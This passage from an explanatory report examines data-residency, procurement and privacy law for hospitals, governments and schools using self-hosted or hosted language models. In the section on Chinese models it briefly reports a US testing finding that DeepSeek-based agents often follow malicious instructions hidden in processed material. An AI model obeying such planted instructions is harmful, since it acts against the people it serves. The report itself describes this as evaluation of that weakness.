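| French HDS | Location, certification, contract | European Economic Area | Certified host |
| German section 393 | Location, certification | Germany, EU, equivalent or adequate country | C5 attestation and German establishment |
| Australian section 77 | Location | Australia | National records stay in Australia |
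| UAE health data law | Location | United Arab Emirates | In-country inference or an official exception |

### The university hospital in Magdeburg

Some hospitals have chosen to self-host although these laws leave them other options. The university hospital in Magdeburg, Germany, launched its own AI platform in March 2025. Its data centre team runs Llama 3.2-Vision 90B, an open-weight model with about 90 billion parameters that can read images as well as text (Grünig, Kriebel and colleagues, 2026, *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model*). The server has two processors with 256 cores in total, 2,304 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a single Nvidia H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. At 16 bits per parameter, the model would need about 180 gigabytes of GPU memory, so the team must have quantised it heavily or kept part of it in ordinary memory.

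Grünig and colleagues reject ChatGPT and many other cloud tools on the grounds that these train on what users type and so gain access to patient data. This is a fair objection to many consumer services, but OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default. The team also valued independence from outside providers and wanted researchers to be able to send large amounts of patient data directly to the model through an API.

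Two months after the launch, 322 of the 1,484 employees in the target group had registered on the platform. The team surveyed them and received 91 complete answers: 40 from administrators, 27 from healthcare staff and 24 from researchers. About 60 percent of respondents used the platform at least once a week, and 40 of the 91 estimated that it saved them at least half an hour a week. Administrators mostly used it for letters and for looking things up, and half the researchers used it to revise scientific papers. Healthcare staff were the main users of its decision support, where a mistake could matter most to patients.

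Of the 91 people, 64 were extremely or moderately satisfied with the platform's speed and reliability. The article gives both 54 and 55 as the number satisfied with the quality of its answers. These totals include people who were only moderately satisfied, so they may overstate how much people liked the platform. In the comments, 34 people criticised the quality of the answers, and 12 of them mentioned false statements such as invented references. Six complained about performance and seven about uploading data. Some wanted the platform to work with PDF files, and others wanted it inside the hospital's record system to help with doctors' reports.

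The survey is reasonable evidence that staff found the platform useful, but weak evidence of how useful, because users estimated their own time savings and early enthusiasts were probably more likely to respond. The team also offered free research data storage to the three departments that returned the most questionnaires. Nobody compared the platform with a hosted model, so the survey cannot show what the hospital gave up by not using one.

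Grünig and colleagues estimate that a self-hosted model costs about €150 per million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. This assumes the server is used for 12 hours each working day over two years. Hosted services charged €10 to €15 per million output tokens, and less for input. At 25.3 tokens per second, the server would produce roughly 550 million tokens in 500 working days, which implies a total cost of about €80,000. The cost per token could be lower if the software answered several requests at once, and would be higher if the server often sat idle. The estimate leaves out maintenance, upgrades and security patches.

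The team says that switching to a DeepSeek model without image processing would halve the figure, but it does not expect self-hosting to become as cheap as a public cloud for professional use. Sustained heavy use can make self-hosting cheaper, but 322 users and one GPU do not reach that level. The team accepts the extra cost in exchange for sovereignty over very sensitive data, though it thinks virtual machines in a secure European cloud might offer a better balance.

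### Hospitals in Japan, China and the United States

Evidence from other hospitals is more limited. Nakamura and colleagues report that Japanese hospitals run language models on internal servers to help with medical documentation while keeping data secure, but they name neither the hospitals nor the models. They mention gpt-oss-120B, Llama 3, DeepSeek and Gemma as examples of open-weight models that organisations can run on fairly modest hardware.

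In early 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, many Chinese hospitals announced that they had installed the company's models, often on their own servers. The announcements show how quickly managers adopted the models, but not how much doctors use them. They also do not show that data law was the cause, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, and a hospital there could not simply have chosen a leading American model.

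Several American hospitals have chosen hosted models instead. In April 2023 Microsoft and Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital record systems, announced that UC San Diego Health, UW Health and Stanford Health Care were starting to use GPT-4 to save staff time by drafting replies to patients' messages. The model runs in Microsoft's cloud, so the hospitals needed no GPUs of their own. The Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston gave its staff GPT-4 through a private service in Microsoft's cloud, for administration and research but not for direct patient care. All four are subject to HIPAA, which people often cite as an obstacle to using hosted models.

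### The proposal for regional self-hosted models

The hospitals in these examples are mostly large or academic. Muslim, Mohd Asri and Lyons (2026) discuss smaller regional hospitals in *Sovereign Language Models for Regional Health Research*, which the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* (JMIR) accepted in August 2026. They observe that most published work on language models in clinical research comes from well-funded academic centres that use commercial clouds. They add that regional services and poorer academic institutions hold most of Europe's long-term patient records, and that much of this material is free text that researchers have barely analysed.

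Under one proposal, each institution would run a model itself and keep patient-level data in-house. The local model could turn doctors' notes into structured entries in OMOP, a standard format for medical data. Researchers would then send the same query to every participating hospital and combine the results, an approach known as federated analysis, so no patient's record would have to leave its hospital. The proposal would build on two existing research networks, OHDSI and EHDEN, and add tiered governance rules. Its authors acknowledge that this would solve some of the usual concerns about language models in research, reduce others and leave some unsolved.

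The EHDS does not require the design Muslim and colleagues propose, though they see the regulation as an opportunity. Article 87 lets an access body use an outside company's machines in the Union, and EU law allows hospitals to buy hosted services for patient care. Their stronger argument is that an institution relying on a foreign frontier model can lose access to it through a commercial or political decision it has no say in. A local copy of the weights protects against that loss in a way that data residency does not.

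Cost and staffing are the main objections to self-hosting. Magdeburg had a specialised data team and still paid about ten times the price of a hosted service. Nakamura and colleagues add that hospitals have few GPUs and strictly separated networks, and that they need high availability and auditable access. They suggest smaller compressed models, shorter inputs and limits on how many requests staff can send, which reduce the hardware needed but make the service somewhat less useful to staff. They also think a cloud service may be better for an institution that cannot keep its systems running around the clock, which probably describes many of the regional hospitals that Muslim and colleagues have in mind.

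The BDPK goes further and argues that large cloud companies protect patient data better than individual hospitals can, because they have backup sites and watch for attacks day and night. It also warns that separate local data centres create isolated stores of data. Federated analysis partly solves this problem for research, but it does not help a doctor who needs the file of a patient transferred from another hospital.

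Sharing a server would reduce the cost per hospital. A regional health service that owns several hospitals could do this and still keep patient data within one organisation. Independent hospitals that shared a server would not meet the paper's definition of sovereignty, because patient data would leave the institution that collected it.

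## Government data and procurement rules

Tax offices and ministries must follow the same privacy law as hospitals, but states also write extra rules for their own data. They classify documents by the harm that disclosure would cause, certify cloud services, and limit what public offices may buy. Britain, for example, marks information as official, secret or top secret. Governments normally keep secret material on networks with no connection to the public internet, so staff on those networks cannot reach an ordinary hosted model. Most of what civil servants write carries only the lowest marking or none, and for this material certification and purchasing rules matter more than classification.

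A French law of May 2024 requires state bodies that put particularly sensitive data in a commercial cloud to choose one protected against access by non-EU authorities. In practice, this means a cloud with the SecNumCloud qualification. Under SecNumCloud, a single non-EU shareholder may hold at most 24 percent of the host, and all non-EU shareholders together may hold at most 39 percent. Germany's C5 criteria test security and require the provider to disclose which courts and laws it is subject to, but do not limit foreign ownership. An American company can therefore obtain a C5 attestation for its own cloud, but not the SecNumCloud qualification.

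### The four levels of the Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on June 3, would give public bodies across the EU a single framework for buying cloud services. According to the Commission, three non-EU companies control over 70 percent of the European cloud market, while EU providers' share fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has not recovered. The Commission also concedes that enforcement of the GDPR "produced compliance solutions rather than concrete changes", meaning that public bodies adjusted their contracts but mostly kept their suppliers, and that data localisation met only some of the public sector's sovereignty needs. The act would therefore regulate who controls the supplier as well as where the data is stored.

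The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) define four "Union assurance levels". A provider needs recognition at one of them to sell cloud services to public bodies.

| Level | Foreign control of the provider | Data and staff | Foreign software | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed, with one condition on software vulnerabilities | Data in the EU by default; some support may come from abroad | No general limit | Self-assessment |
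| 2 | Allowed if the provider shows that it has blocked foreign access and disruption | Data, staff and support in the EU | Allowed with code audits and a plan for replacing it | Independent audit |
| 3 | Barred, except from approved countries | As at level 2, and staff must be EU citizens | As at level 2 | Independent audit |
| 4 | Barred | Sensitive data and all staff in the EU; staff must be EU citizens | No foreign control over its development | Independent audit |

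The level 1 condition concerns countries that require companies to report software vulnerabilities to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has had such a rule since 2021, so the condition probably excludes Chinese-owned clouds from even the lowest level, but American companies can meet it.

At level 2, a provider with a foreign parent has to show that it has legal, technical and organisational measures that prevent the parent, or the parent's government, from accessing customers' data or interrupting the service. Read strictly, this requirement would be hard for any American company to meet, as Microsoft France's testimony to the French Senate suggests. It would be even harder to meet for a hosted language model, which has to process readable text. Much will depend on what auditors accept as prevention.

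Level 3 excludes providers under foreign control unless the Commission has approved the controlling country. To qualify, a country needs an adequacy decision under the GDPR and an open cloud market that gives European companies equal access to public contracts. It must also lack the power to obtain data in ways that conflict with EU law, to make a provider cut off its customers, or to withhold the latest technology from them. The United States has an adequacy decision for now, but it would probably fail the other tests because of the CLOUD Act, sanctions and export controls.

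At level 4, no foreign company may control how a software component is designed, maintained or developed. The framework does not cover hardware, so a level 4 service could run entirely on American chips.

Some current model services would not meet even level 1, which requires metadata and telemetry to stay in the EU unless the public body explicitly requires otherwise. Anthropic's own API would fail on storage and OpenAI's on metadata. A large cloud company that keeps stored data and metadata in Europe could offer the same models at level 1 and might pass a level 2 audit with them.

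At level 3, an American company could not run the model itself. A European company might still run a closed American model under licence, because the level permits foreign software if the provider blocks remote interference and has the security-relevant parts audited. Few frontier developers are likely to hand over their weights on those terms, so open-weight models would be the easier choice. Even open-weight models such as Llama and R1 could have difficulty meeting level 4, because Meta and DeepSeek control their development. The annex borrows a legal definition of software as computer code, and it is unclear whether that includes weights. None of the levels requires self-hosting, because a European cloud company can in principle reach all four.

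### How a public body gets its level

Within a year of the Act's entry into force, and every two years after that, each member state would have to assess which public activities use cloud services and contribute to "the preservation of public order". It would look at the sectors covered by NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, and at areas such as defence, justice and policing. For each activity it identified, it would choose level 2, 3 or 4 after considering how sensitive the data is and how much harm unlawful foreign access or an interruption would do. Other activities would fall under level 1. The state would send the results to the Commission, which could impose a different level. A public body that had to change supplier would have up to 12 months to move.

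NIS2 covers health and public administration, so a public hospital's record system could be placed at level 2 or higher if the state finds that it contributes to public order. The directive does not list education as a sector, and an ordinary school would most likely stay at level 1. Private hospitals may carry out a similar assessment voluntarily. The Commission could later make the assessment compulsory for private organisations in highly critical sectors.

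A public body may depart from its level in exceptional cases, for instance if no recognised service can supply what it needs and no adequate alternative exists, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive. This exception could matter a great deal for language models. If every recognised service offered a model too weak for the task, a public body could argue for buying an unrecognised service instead of having to accept a weak model or run its own server.

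The purchasing rules apply to authorities that buy cloud computing services. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) cites a definition of cloud computing from the EU's cybersecurity agency similar to the one used for Germany's section 393. A server that a ministry buys for its own use hardly fits this definition, so a self-hosted model presumably needs no recognition and, as in German healthcare, would involve less paperwork than a hosted one.

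The bill is still some way from becoming law. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, will decide on an equal footing, according to the European Parliament's procedure summary, *Cloud and AI Development Act*. In July, the Socialists and Democrats, one of Parliament's large groups, chose Nicola Zingaretti to follow the bill for them (Magenta's *Zingaretti appointed S&D rapporteur on the European regulation on cloud computing*, 2026). In November, members of Parliament argued that the Act should give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its companies compete globally (Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers*, 2026). The European Parliamentary Research Service still listed the bill as legislation in progress on November 18. The Commission's budget plan has a start-up period from 2028 to 2030, so the levels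 cannot explain any choice of model a public body has made so far.

### Critics of the bill

In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Open Future, 2026), Zuzanna Warso, of the European think tank Open Future, and Kristina Irion, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, examine the bill's sovereignty rules and conclude that the bill is more likely to preserve the status quo than to change it. About 70 percent of public activities would stay at level 1, because states need only assess activities that contribute to public order. A benefits office could hold very sensitive files without the state ever assessing its risks. Warso and Irion also expect level 2 to leave room for "sovereign cloud" arrangements with the large American companies. The University of Amsterdam's *EU plan for cloud and AI falls short on digital autonomy* (2026) reports the Commission's estimate that only 10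 percent of use cases need the highest levels, which exclude foreign providers. If both figures cover the same activities, roughly a fifth of public activity would be at level 2.

Irion goes further and warns that the proposal could stop public bodies from deliberately choosing a European alternative. Whether it would depends on the reading of Article 30, under which bodies outside the public-order list "shall use" services recognised at level 1. A town could still award its contract to a European company, since a provider recognised at a higher level must also meet the lower ones. But if level 1 is a fixed requirement rather than a minimum, it is doubtful whether the town could make European ownership a condition of the tender. Parliament could remove the doubt by adding "at least" to the article.

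Open Future also finds a gap in the annex's rules on AI training. From level 2 upwards, the annex prohibits foreign-operated AI systems from training on data generated by using the service. The prohibition does not clearly cover everything a customer puts in, and the annex does not expressly stop a provider from training on customers' data inside the EU. A public body would still need a contract term on training.

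American technology companies have the opposite complaint. CCIA's *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026), from a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, argues that the bill excludes trusted suppliers because of where they are headquartered. It warns of discrimination "in 27 different ways", because each member state would decide which level each activity needs. It adds that no major technology-producing country, including the EU itself, could pass the test for approved countries at level 3.

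CCIA is right that levels 3 and 4 discriminate by ownership, which is their purpose. It wants verifiable technical criteria instead, but these cannot fully replace an ownership rule for a hosted language model, because a company that processes readable text can be ordered to hand it over. The warning about a market shutdown looks exaggerated if 90 percent of use cases remain open to foreign companies. Fragmentation is a more reasonable worry. Two countries might assign different levels to the same kind of hospital system for years, even though recognition would be valid throughout the EU and the Commission would set a common method and could overrule national results.

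European suppliers are more favourable. Thirteen European cloud providers backed the Commission's plans two days before it published them, according to Reuters' *European cloud providers back EU push to cut reliance on US tech* (2026). These providers would gain customers from stricter levels. Connect Europe (2026), which represents telecoms operators, welcomes common sovereignty criteria but wants them to be proportionate and not to duplicate other EU law.

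The legal scholar Andrii Paziuk argues that the EU Cloud and AI Act bill checks the supplier but treats the public body mainly as a purchaser (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Paziuk on Public Authority under the EU Cloud and AI Act*, 2026). An authority must by law give reasons for its decisions and correct mistakes, so it needs enough control over the system to do both. Certifying the supplier does not guarantee that control, and neither does self-hosting a model that the authority's staff do not understand.

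Relying on a foreign supplier also creates a risk of losing the service, and a local copy of the weights protects against that. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*, a law firm's note, cites the abrupt suspension of a leading American AI model nine days after the Commission presented its package.

### American authorisation of hosted models

The United States has strict rules for government data too, but they have not pushed its agencies towards open weights. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which began in 2011, gives cloud services a common security assessment that every federal agency can reuse. It has sorted services into low, moderate and high impact levels by the damage a breach or failure would cause. Higher levels have more security requirements, and outside assessors normally test whether services meet them.

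The Defense Department adds its own impact levels. Level 2 covers public and other low-risk information. Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified information, and level 5 is stricter. Level 6 covers information classified as secret. Data at level 4 and above must normally stay under American jurisdiction, and the department restricts which staff may handle it. These location and personnel rules resemble the upper levels of the European bill.

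American providers can meet these rules. Microsoft announced in April 2025 that its service for OpenAI's models had authorisation for every classification level of US government data, including top secret. Amazon obtained approval for some Claude and Llama models at FedRAMP high and defence impact levels 4 and 5. The providers run these models in separate government regions. The approved version may be older than the one on general sale, because each new model or feature can need further review.

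The United States differs from Europe mainly in its supply of domestic models. If only a domestic company may handle the data, an American agency can still choose among several frontier models. Under the same rule, a French or German buyer is limited to Mistral, the main European developer of large language models, or an open-weight model run by a European company. Strict government rules therefore favour open weights where the leading closed models are foreign. An American agency needs some other reason to self-host, such as a network that no approved service reaches.

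### What governments have deployed

DINUM, the French state's digital directorate, developed Albert from open-weight models, including some from Meta and Mistral, to help civil servants answer citizens' questions. Gabriel Attal, then prime minister, presented it in April 2024 as a sovereign French tool. DINUM also offers models to other public bodies through an API hosted on SecNumCloud-qualified servers. This keeps the data out of reach of American companies, but where a commercial host owns the servers, the arrangement is a rented sovereign cloud rather than strictly self-hosting.

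ITZBund, the German federal government's central IT provider, operates an AI portal called KIPITZ. The portal runs open-weight models in ITZBund's own data centres for ministries and federal agencies, with the stated aims of data protection and digital sovereignty. This is self-hosting for the federal administration as a whole, but an individual agency that uses the portal still sends its prompts to another federal organisation.

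Singapore's government technology agency chose hosted frontier models for Pair, its assistant for civil servants, initially using OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. To address concerns about confidentiality, the agency made a contract under which Microsoft and OpenAI would not see the government's data, and it limited how sensitive the material in prompts could be.

Japan's Digital Agency introduced an assistant called Gennai for its staff in May 2025. It ran Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud, and in October 2025 OpenAI announced that its models would be available in Gennai too. The agency adopted AI because Japan is ageing and short of public workers. It did not wait for a domestic model, but it later invited Japanese developers to offer models for Gennai, so sovereignty was also a consideration. The Philippines has also turned to an American company. O'Grady's *Philippines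 to use AI to improve public service delivery* reports that the country's technology department and Google Cloud agreed to build AI into public services over several years.

Switzerland's Apertus is a model, not a deployment, although it often appears in lists of government AI. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released open-weight versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters in September 2025, along with the training code and documentation of the training data. Any office or commercial host can run it.

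In these cases, governments with similar concerns about confidentiality made different choices. France and Germany treated an American host as the problem, while Singapore and Japan accepted one with safeguards. The cases are prominent but not a representative sample, and the governments' stated reasons may leave out price or existing contracts.

### Restrictions on Chinese-made models

Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so official restrictions on Chinese models affect what a self-hosting institution can run. Most of these restrictions date from the months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and many concern its app and online service. Italy's privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as unlawful because it sent personal data to China without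 adequate safeguards. Neither objection applies when a hospital runs the model on its own server.

Bans for government staff are often less clear about self-hosted models. Texas prohibited DeepSeek on government-issued devices in January 2025, and Australia ordered federal bodies in February to remove DeepSeek's "products, applications and web services". Both measures plainly cover the app. An Australian ministry wanting to run R1 offline would have to decide whether downloaded weights are a DeepSeek product, and a cautious official would probably assume they are.

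The Czech cybersecurity agency's warning of July 2025, which accompanied a ban in the state administration, covers DeepSeek's applications, websites and APIs. The agency expressly exempts open-source DeepSeek models that an organisation runs locally, without any contact with the company's servers, because it sees the danger as one of data access and Chinese legal powers.

The US Congress required the Defense Department to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent High-Flyer from its systems, with limited exceptions, in the defence authorisation act for 2026, signed in December 2025. The restriction depends on who developed the AI, so it appears to cover model weights run on an offline machine. Such a ban makes sense if the concern is the model's behaviour. In September 2025 a US government testing centre reported that software agents built on DeepSeek's models were much more likely than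 those built on American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they process, a weakness that running the weights locally does not remove.

The European bill does not ban Chinese-made models. A European cloud company could apparently offer R1 up to level 3 if it prevents any remote interference, because the rule about reporting vulnerabilities depends on which country controls the provider, not where the model was trained. At level 4, this again depends on whether weights count as software.

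## Student data in schools and universities

Rules on classified documents and sovereign clouds rarely affect schools and universities, even though many are public bodies. Student and general privacy laws matter more, but in the United States and Europe neither does much to restrict where an institution stores its data.

Most school pupils are minors, while most university students are adults. A typical school has little technical staff, so it uses whatever its municipality or state selects. Many universities own research computing clusters and employ the staff to run them.

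### FERPA and COPPA in the United States

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974 applies to American schools and universities that receive federal education money. It protects education records, such as marks and disciplinary files, that an institution or someone acting for it keeps about a student. The institution normally needs consent to disclose these records, either from a parent or, if the student is 18 or at university, from the student. Under one exception, it may treat an outside company as a "school official" if the company does work that the institution's own staff would otherwise do, uses the records only for that purpose and handles them under the institution's direct control. The provider of a hosted language model can qualify if its contract meets these conditions.

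AISN's *How To Get FERPA-Compliant Cloud Storage*, a hosting company's guide, says that FERPA does not distinguish between domestic and foreign storage, but still recommends keeping records in the country. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, adds that FERPA does not prohibit cloud hosting, although other federal, state or local laws may be stricter. Both companies sell storage, but their accounts are consistent with the regulator's. The US Department of Education's *Data Security* says that FERPA requires "reasonable methods" of protecting records but no specific security controls.

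The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) protects children under 13 and applies to companies that run commercial websites and apps, not to schools. A company must send parents a notice directly, post another online, and obtain verifiable parental consent (law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Asking every parent in a class is slow, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long accepted a school's consent on the parents' behalf when the company uses the data only for education. The FTC proposed adding this practice to its rules in 2024, but its *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) left it out to avoid a conflict with the Department of Education's planned changes to FERPA. *A view from DC*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports general agreement that it is unclear how COPPA applies to outside software in schools.

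The amended COPPA rule requires companies to publish a data retention policy in their online privacy notice by April 22, 2026, according to Fenwick's *What the Amended COPPA Rule Means for Data Retention Practices*. This affects how long a chatbot company may keep a child's prompts, but not the country in which it keeps them. COPPA would hardly affect a public school that runs its own model, because the school is not a commercial operator. Self-hosting is therefore slightly simpler in law, much as in German healthcare, but few schools could run a model themselves.

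### The Danish Chromebook case

European regulators have applied the GDPR to school software most persistently in Denmark. One case there began in 2019, when a father in Elsinore complained about his eight-year-old son's Chromebook, a laptop that runs Google's software. According to DKNYT's *Datatilsynet*, a classmate had used it to comment on a YouTube video, and the boy's full name, class and school appeared with the comment. About half of Denmark's municipalities used Google's platform in their schools.

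In July 2022 the Danish regulator, Datatilsynet, banned Elsinore from processing personal data with Google Workspace until the municipality had assessed the risks and made its use comply with the GDPR. DKNYT, a news service for local government, attributed the decision to the risk of American authorities obtaining pupils' data. The regulator's own summary, the EDPB's *The Danish DPA imposes a ban on the use of Google Workspace* (2022), gives broader reasons. Elsinore had failed to assess some of the risks, and its contract allowed transfers outside Europe for technical support without the necessary protection. The regulator suspended the ban that September, then issued the same orders to Elsinore and 52 other municipalities.

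In its next decision, Datatilsynet (2024) accepted that schools could pass pupils' data to Google to deliver the service and keep it secure. But it found no sufficiently clear basis in the Danish school act for letting Google use the data to improve its products, measure the performance of its browser and operating system, or develop new features. It suggested three ways to comply, none of which involved moving the data to Denmark: the municipalities could stop sending data for these purposes, Google could stop using it for them, or parliament could pass a clearer law. In June 2024 Google promised to stop collecting and using the pupils' data, and the regulator accepted this while leaving some contract questions open, according to DKNYT's *Datatilsynet godkender Chromebook-løsning*.

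Location became important again on January 29, 2026, when the regulator seriously criticised 51 municipalities. Goldschmieding (2026) reports in *Nyt om persondataret i Danmark* that the regulator had looked especially at how they justified and documented the processing by Google's sub-processors outside the EU. It did not ban the products, but it warned that hiring a processor would probably breach the GDPR if the municipality could not ensure protection equivalent to the EU's at those sub-processors.

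On the same day, it published advice on vague contract terms that let a supplier transfer data abroad in special cases. A municipality that leaves such a term in place may be treated as having accepted the transfers, and could even be criminally liable. The advice matters for any school that buys a hosted model on standard terms.

Self-hosting would have solved only part of the Danish problem. During the case, the municipalities' association told the regulator, Datatilsynet, that Google was the controller for all processing in the Chromebook's operating system and browser. If pupils had used a locally run model on a Chromebook, their prompts would not have gone to a model provider, but Google would still have received data from the device. Datatilsynet also told schools planning to move to Microsoft 365 that they would face a corresponding issue, according to IAPP's *Denmark's DPA explains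 system migration concerns following Chromebook case* (2024).

### Microsoft 365 in Germany

German regulators have become more favourable to Microsoft 365, the office package that includes Teams and offers the AI assistant Copilot as an add-on. In November 2022 their joint body, the Datenschutzkonferenz (2022), concluded that customers could not prove, on the basis of Microsoft's standard contract, that they were using the package lawfully. Data transfers abroad were one of its seven criticisms.

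Three years later Hesse's regulator, HBDI (2025), went through the same seven points in ten rounds of talks with Microsoft and found that lawful use was possible. On transfers, it relied on the EU-US Data Privacy Framework and on changes that keep most of Microsoft's processing in the European Economic Area. HBDI worked from Microsoft's descriptions and promises and ran no technical tests, which weakens its conclusion. It also left digital sovereignty out of its legal assessment. The law firm Loschelder's *Microsoft 365 datenschutzkonform* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the joint body had commissioned a new assessment but had not published a result, and had never formally withdrawn its 2022 finding.

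HBDI wrote for public bodies and companies in general, not for schools, and lawful use depends on customers meeting their own obligations. Public educational institutions are usually responsible for their own compliance, as the lawyers Hessel and Kiefer (2023) note in a template for assessing Microsoft 365. They have to decide whether the GDPR requires a formal impact assessment and, if so, carry it out. A university can give this work to its data protection office, but a primary school may have only the head teacher to do it, using a template.

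### Chinese localisation

China's Personal Information Protection Law requires state bodies to store personal data in mainland China. They may send it abroad only when truly necessary and after a security assessment. The rule extends to organisations that the law authorises to manage public affairs, which probably includes public universities when they award degrees. The law also treats data about children under 14 as sensitive and requires a parent's consent to process it. A Chinese university can still meet the storage rule with a hosted model, since several domestic companies run strong models on servers in China.

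### Shared services built on open-weight models

The largest academic service in Germany is Chat AI, which GWDG, the joint computing centre of the University of Göttingen and the Max Planck Society, runs for other institutions. By September 2025 GWDG's AI services had more than 400 institutions and 700,000 users, according to a talk by one of its developers, *Souveräne KI-(Grund)versorgung in Deutschland* (Kunkel, 2025). Chat AI then offered 18 open-weight models free and 10 others for a fee. By May 2026 the open-weight models included versions of Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss, according to the University of Bremen's *GWDG Chat AI* (2026).

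GWDG built the service on a research cluster it already had. Such clusters usually put computing jobs in a queue, which suits a long simulation but not someone waiting for a chatbot's answer. *Chat AI* (2024), the developers' paper, describes how they let the cluster's ordinary scheduling software also run language models that answer immediately, without permanently taking machines away from research. The system starts more copies of a model as requests increase. According to Yahyapour (2024), a model with 70 billion parameters needs four H100 GPUs, and at least one copy of each model has to run all the time because starting one can take up to ten minutes.

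Chat AI belongs to KISSKI, an AI centre that the federal research ministry funds with €23 million until December 2027. That sum covers research, advice to companies and machines for training models as well as Chat AI. Kunkel estimates that a basic service for all 3.6 million people at German universities would cost €4.8 million a year, or about €1.33 per person. That looks optimistic, because the plan allows €18 million for 1,440 GPUs and the machines around them, or €12,500 per GPU, which is well below the usual price of an H100. Even at a few times that estimate, the service would be cheap per person, but Kunkel adds that universities can hardly pay for introducing AI and that long-term funding is missing.

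The German state of North Rhine-Westphalia started a second service, Inferenz NRW, on April 1, 2026. It offers models such as Mistral Small 4 and gpt-oss to all the state's universities. The state science ministry pays, so the universities can use it free for now, according to TU Dortmund's *„Inferenz NRW“ ist gestartet* (2026).

At most of these universities, students' prompts go to a computing centre outside the institution, so the model is not self-hosted in the strict sense. GWDG's *Institutional Access to AI Services* advises universities that they do not legally need a data processing contract, but that one is useful in case someone enters personal data by accident. GWDG seems to assume that nobody will enter student records on purpose. A university that wants to use the service for these records should sign a contract, because GWDG would be processing them on the university's behalf.

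### Hosted services in schools and universities

Other institutions have bought hosted models on a similar scale. California State University announced in February 2025 that it would give ChatGPT Edu, the university version of OpenAI's ChatGPT, to more than 460,000 students and 63,000 employees. Estonia's national programme, AI Leap, began in September 2025 with about 20,000 upper-secondary pupils and 3,000 teachers, under an agreement with OpenAI. ChatGPT Edu customers can have their data stored in Europe. The Technical University of Munich has offered Microsoft's Copilot to all its students since July 2024.

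Under a framework contract for Swiss schools, Microsoft undertakes to store Microsoft 365 data outside Switzerland, in Ireland and the Netherlands, and accepts Swiss law and Swiss courts, according to Kanton Solothurn's *Leitfaden Microsoft 365 im Bildungsbereich*. The specialist agency Educa negotiated the contract, which gives small schools terms they could not have negotiated alone. Each school has to sign a declaration to join. Switch, the universities' network organisation, has a framework contract for higher education.

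### Law, hardware, price and policy

Privacy law does not explain these differences well. Estonia and Germany chose differently under the same GDPR, as did Munich and Göttingen. Chat AI itself passes some requests to outside companies. According to the University of Duisburg-Essen's *Chat AI*, when someone at the university picks an OpenAI model, GWDG forwards the text to Microsoft without the user's identity. The law still influences how universities present the service. The University of Bremen's *ChatAI* introduces it as "data-protection-compliant" access, and easier compliance may well have helped persuade administrators.

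Existing hardware better explains why GWDG could start early and why universities, not schools, built such services. But hundreds of institutions without a suitable cluster also joined, and price probably mattered more to them. Duisburg-Essen pays for commercial models by the amount of text but pays nothing for open-weight models, and it encourages users to choose the open-weight ones. However, public subsidy keeps the price low, and GWDG has also subsidised OpenAI and Anthropic models for its own members.

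Policy is therefore the best explanation of the four. German ministries paid for shared machines, while Estonia's government and California State's administration chose to buy access to hosted models. The decision is even more political for schools, because few could run a model or negotiate with a provider by themselves. The evidence for this ranking is weak, since it comes from a few prominent cases.

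### Pupils' privacy and their safety

Schools have a duty of care to minors that can conflict with privacy. A pupil may tell a chatbot about self-harm or abuse at home before telling any adult, and the school cannot help if nobody can read the conversation. But if teachers can read everything, pupils lose a private place to ask embarrassing questions, and those who most need help may stop asking.

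Governments expect schools to monitor students but also to limit the data they collect. American schools that receive federal discounts on internet access must monitor what minors do online. In January 2025, England's Department for Education published safety expectations under which AI products for schools should log activity and alert supervisors to harmful content. Yet privacy law requires the same schools to collect no more data than they need. FERPA lets a school disclose records without consent in a health or safety emergency, but it does not specify how much the school should monitor students beforehand.

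Monitoring can also raise false alarms, which lead staff to read a pupil's private messages for no benefit, although other alerts may protect a child.

The features that make university services private would be awkward in a school. GWDG guarantees, with some exceptions, that *Chat AI* stores no chat histories, so a counsellor could not go back to a worrying exchange. When GWDG forwards a prompt without the user's identity, the outside company may recognise a suicidal message but cannot tell the university who wrote it. This trade-off for privacy is reasonable for adult students but much harder to defend for twelve-year-olds.

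Hosting the model locally lets a school or state decide what to record, but it does not resolve the conflict, because someone must then build the alerts and respond to them, including at night. Even if a provider supplies the detection, only the school can link an account to a child and call a parent.

A sensible compromise for younger pupils would be to check messages automatically, show flagged passages to one trained member of staff, and store only those passages, for a short time. Pupils should know about this before they start typing. Wherever the server is located, such a system would still miss some children in danger and show staff the messages of others who are not.

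## Ways to meet the rules without self-hosting

None of the health, government or education laws described so far requires an institution to run its own model. They mostly restrict where data may go and who may read it. Companies sell services that meet these restrictions to very different degrees, from the simplest, which changes only where the provider stores data, to the most demanding, which places a closed model on the customer's premises. An institution can also remove personal data from a request or send the request to a different model before anything leaves its network.

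### Regional storage and inference

OpenAI's API offers ten storage regions, but only the American, European and Emirati ones also keep inference in the region. In the other seven, including Canada, India and Japan, the regional setting satisfies a rule about storage but not a law that bans processing abroad.

OpenAI charges 10 percent more under these settings for models released since March 5, 2026. Customers must ask its sales staff whether they qualify, and those who choose a region outside the United States must also accept special retention terms. The surcharge is small compared with the cost of self-hosting. On the Magdeburg hospital's figures, it would raise a hosted service's price from €15 to €16.50 per million output tokens, while the hospital's own server costs about €150 for the same output.

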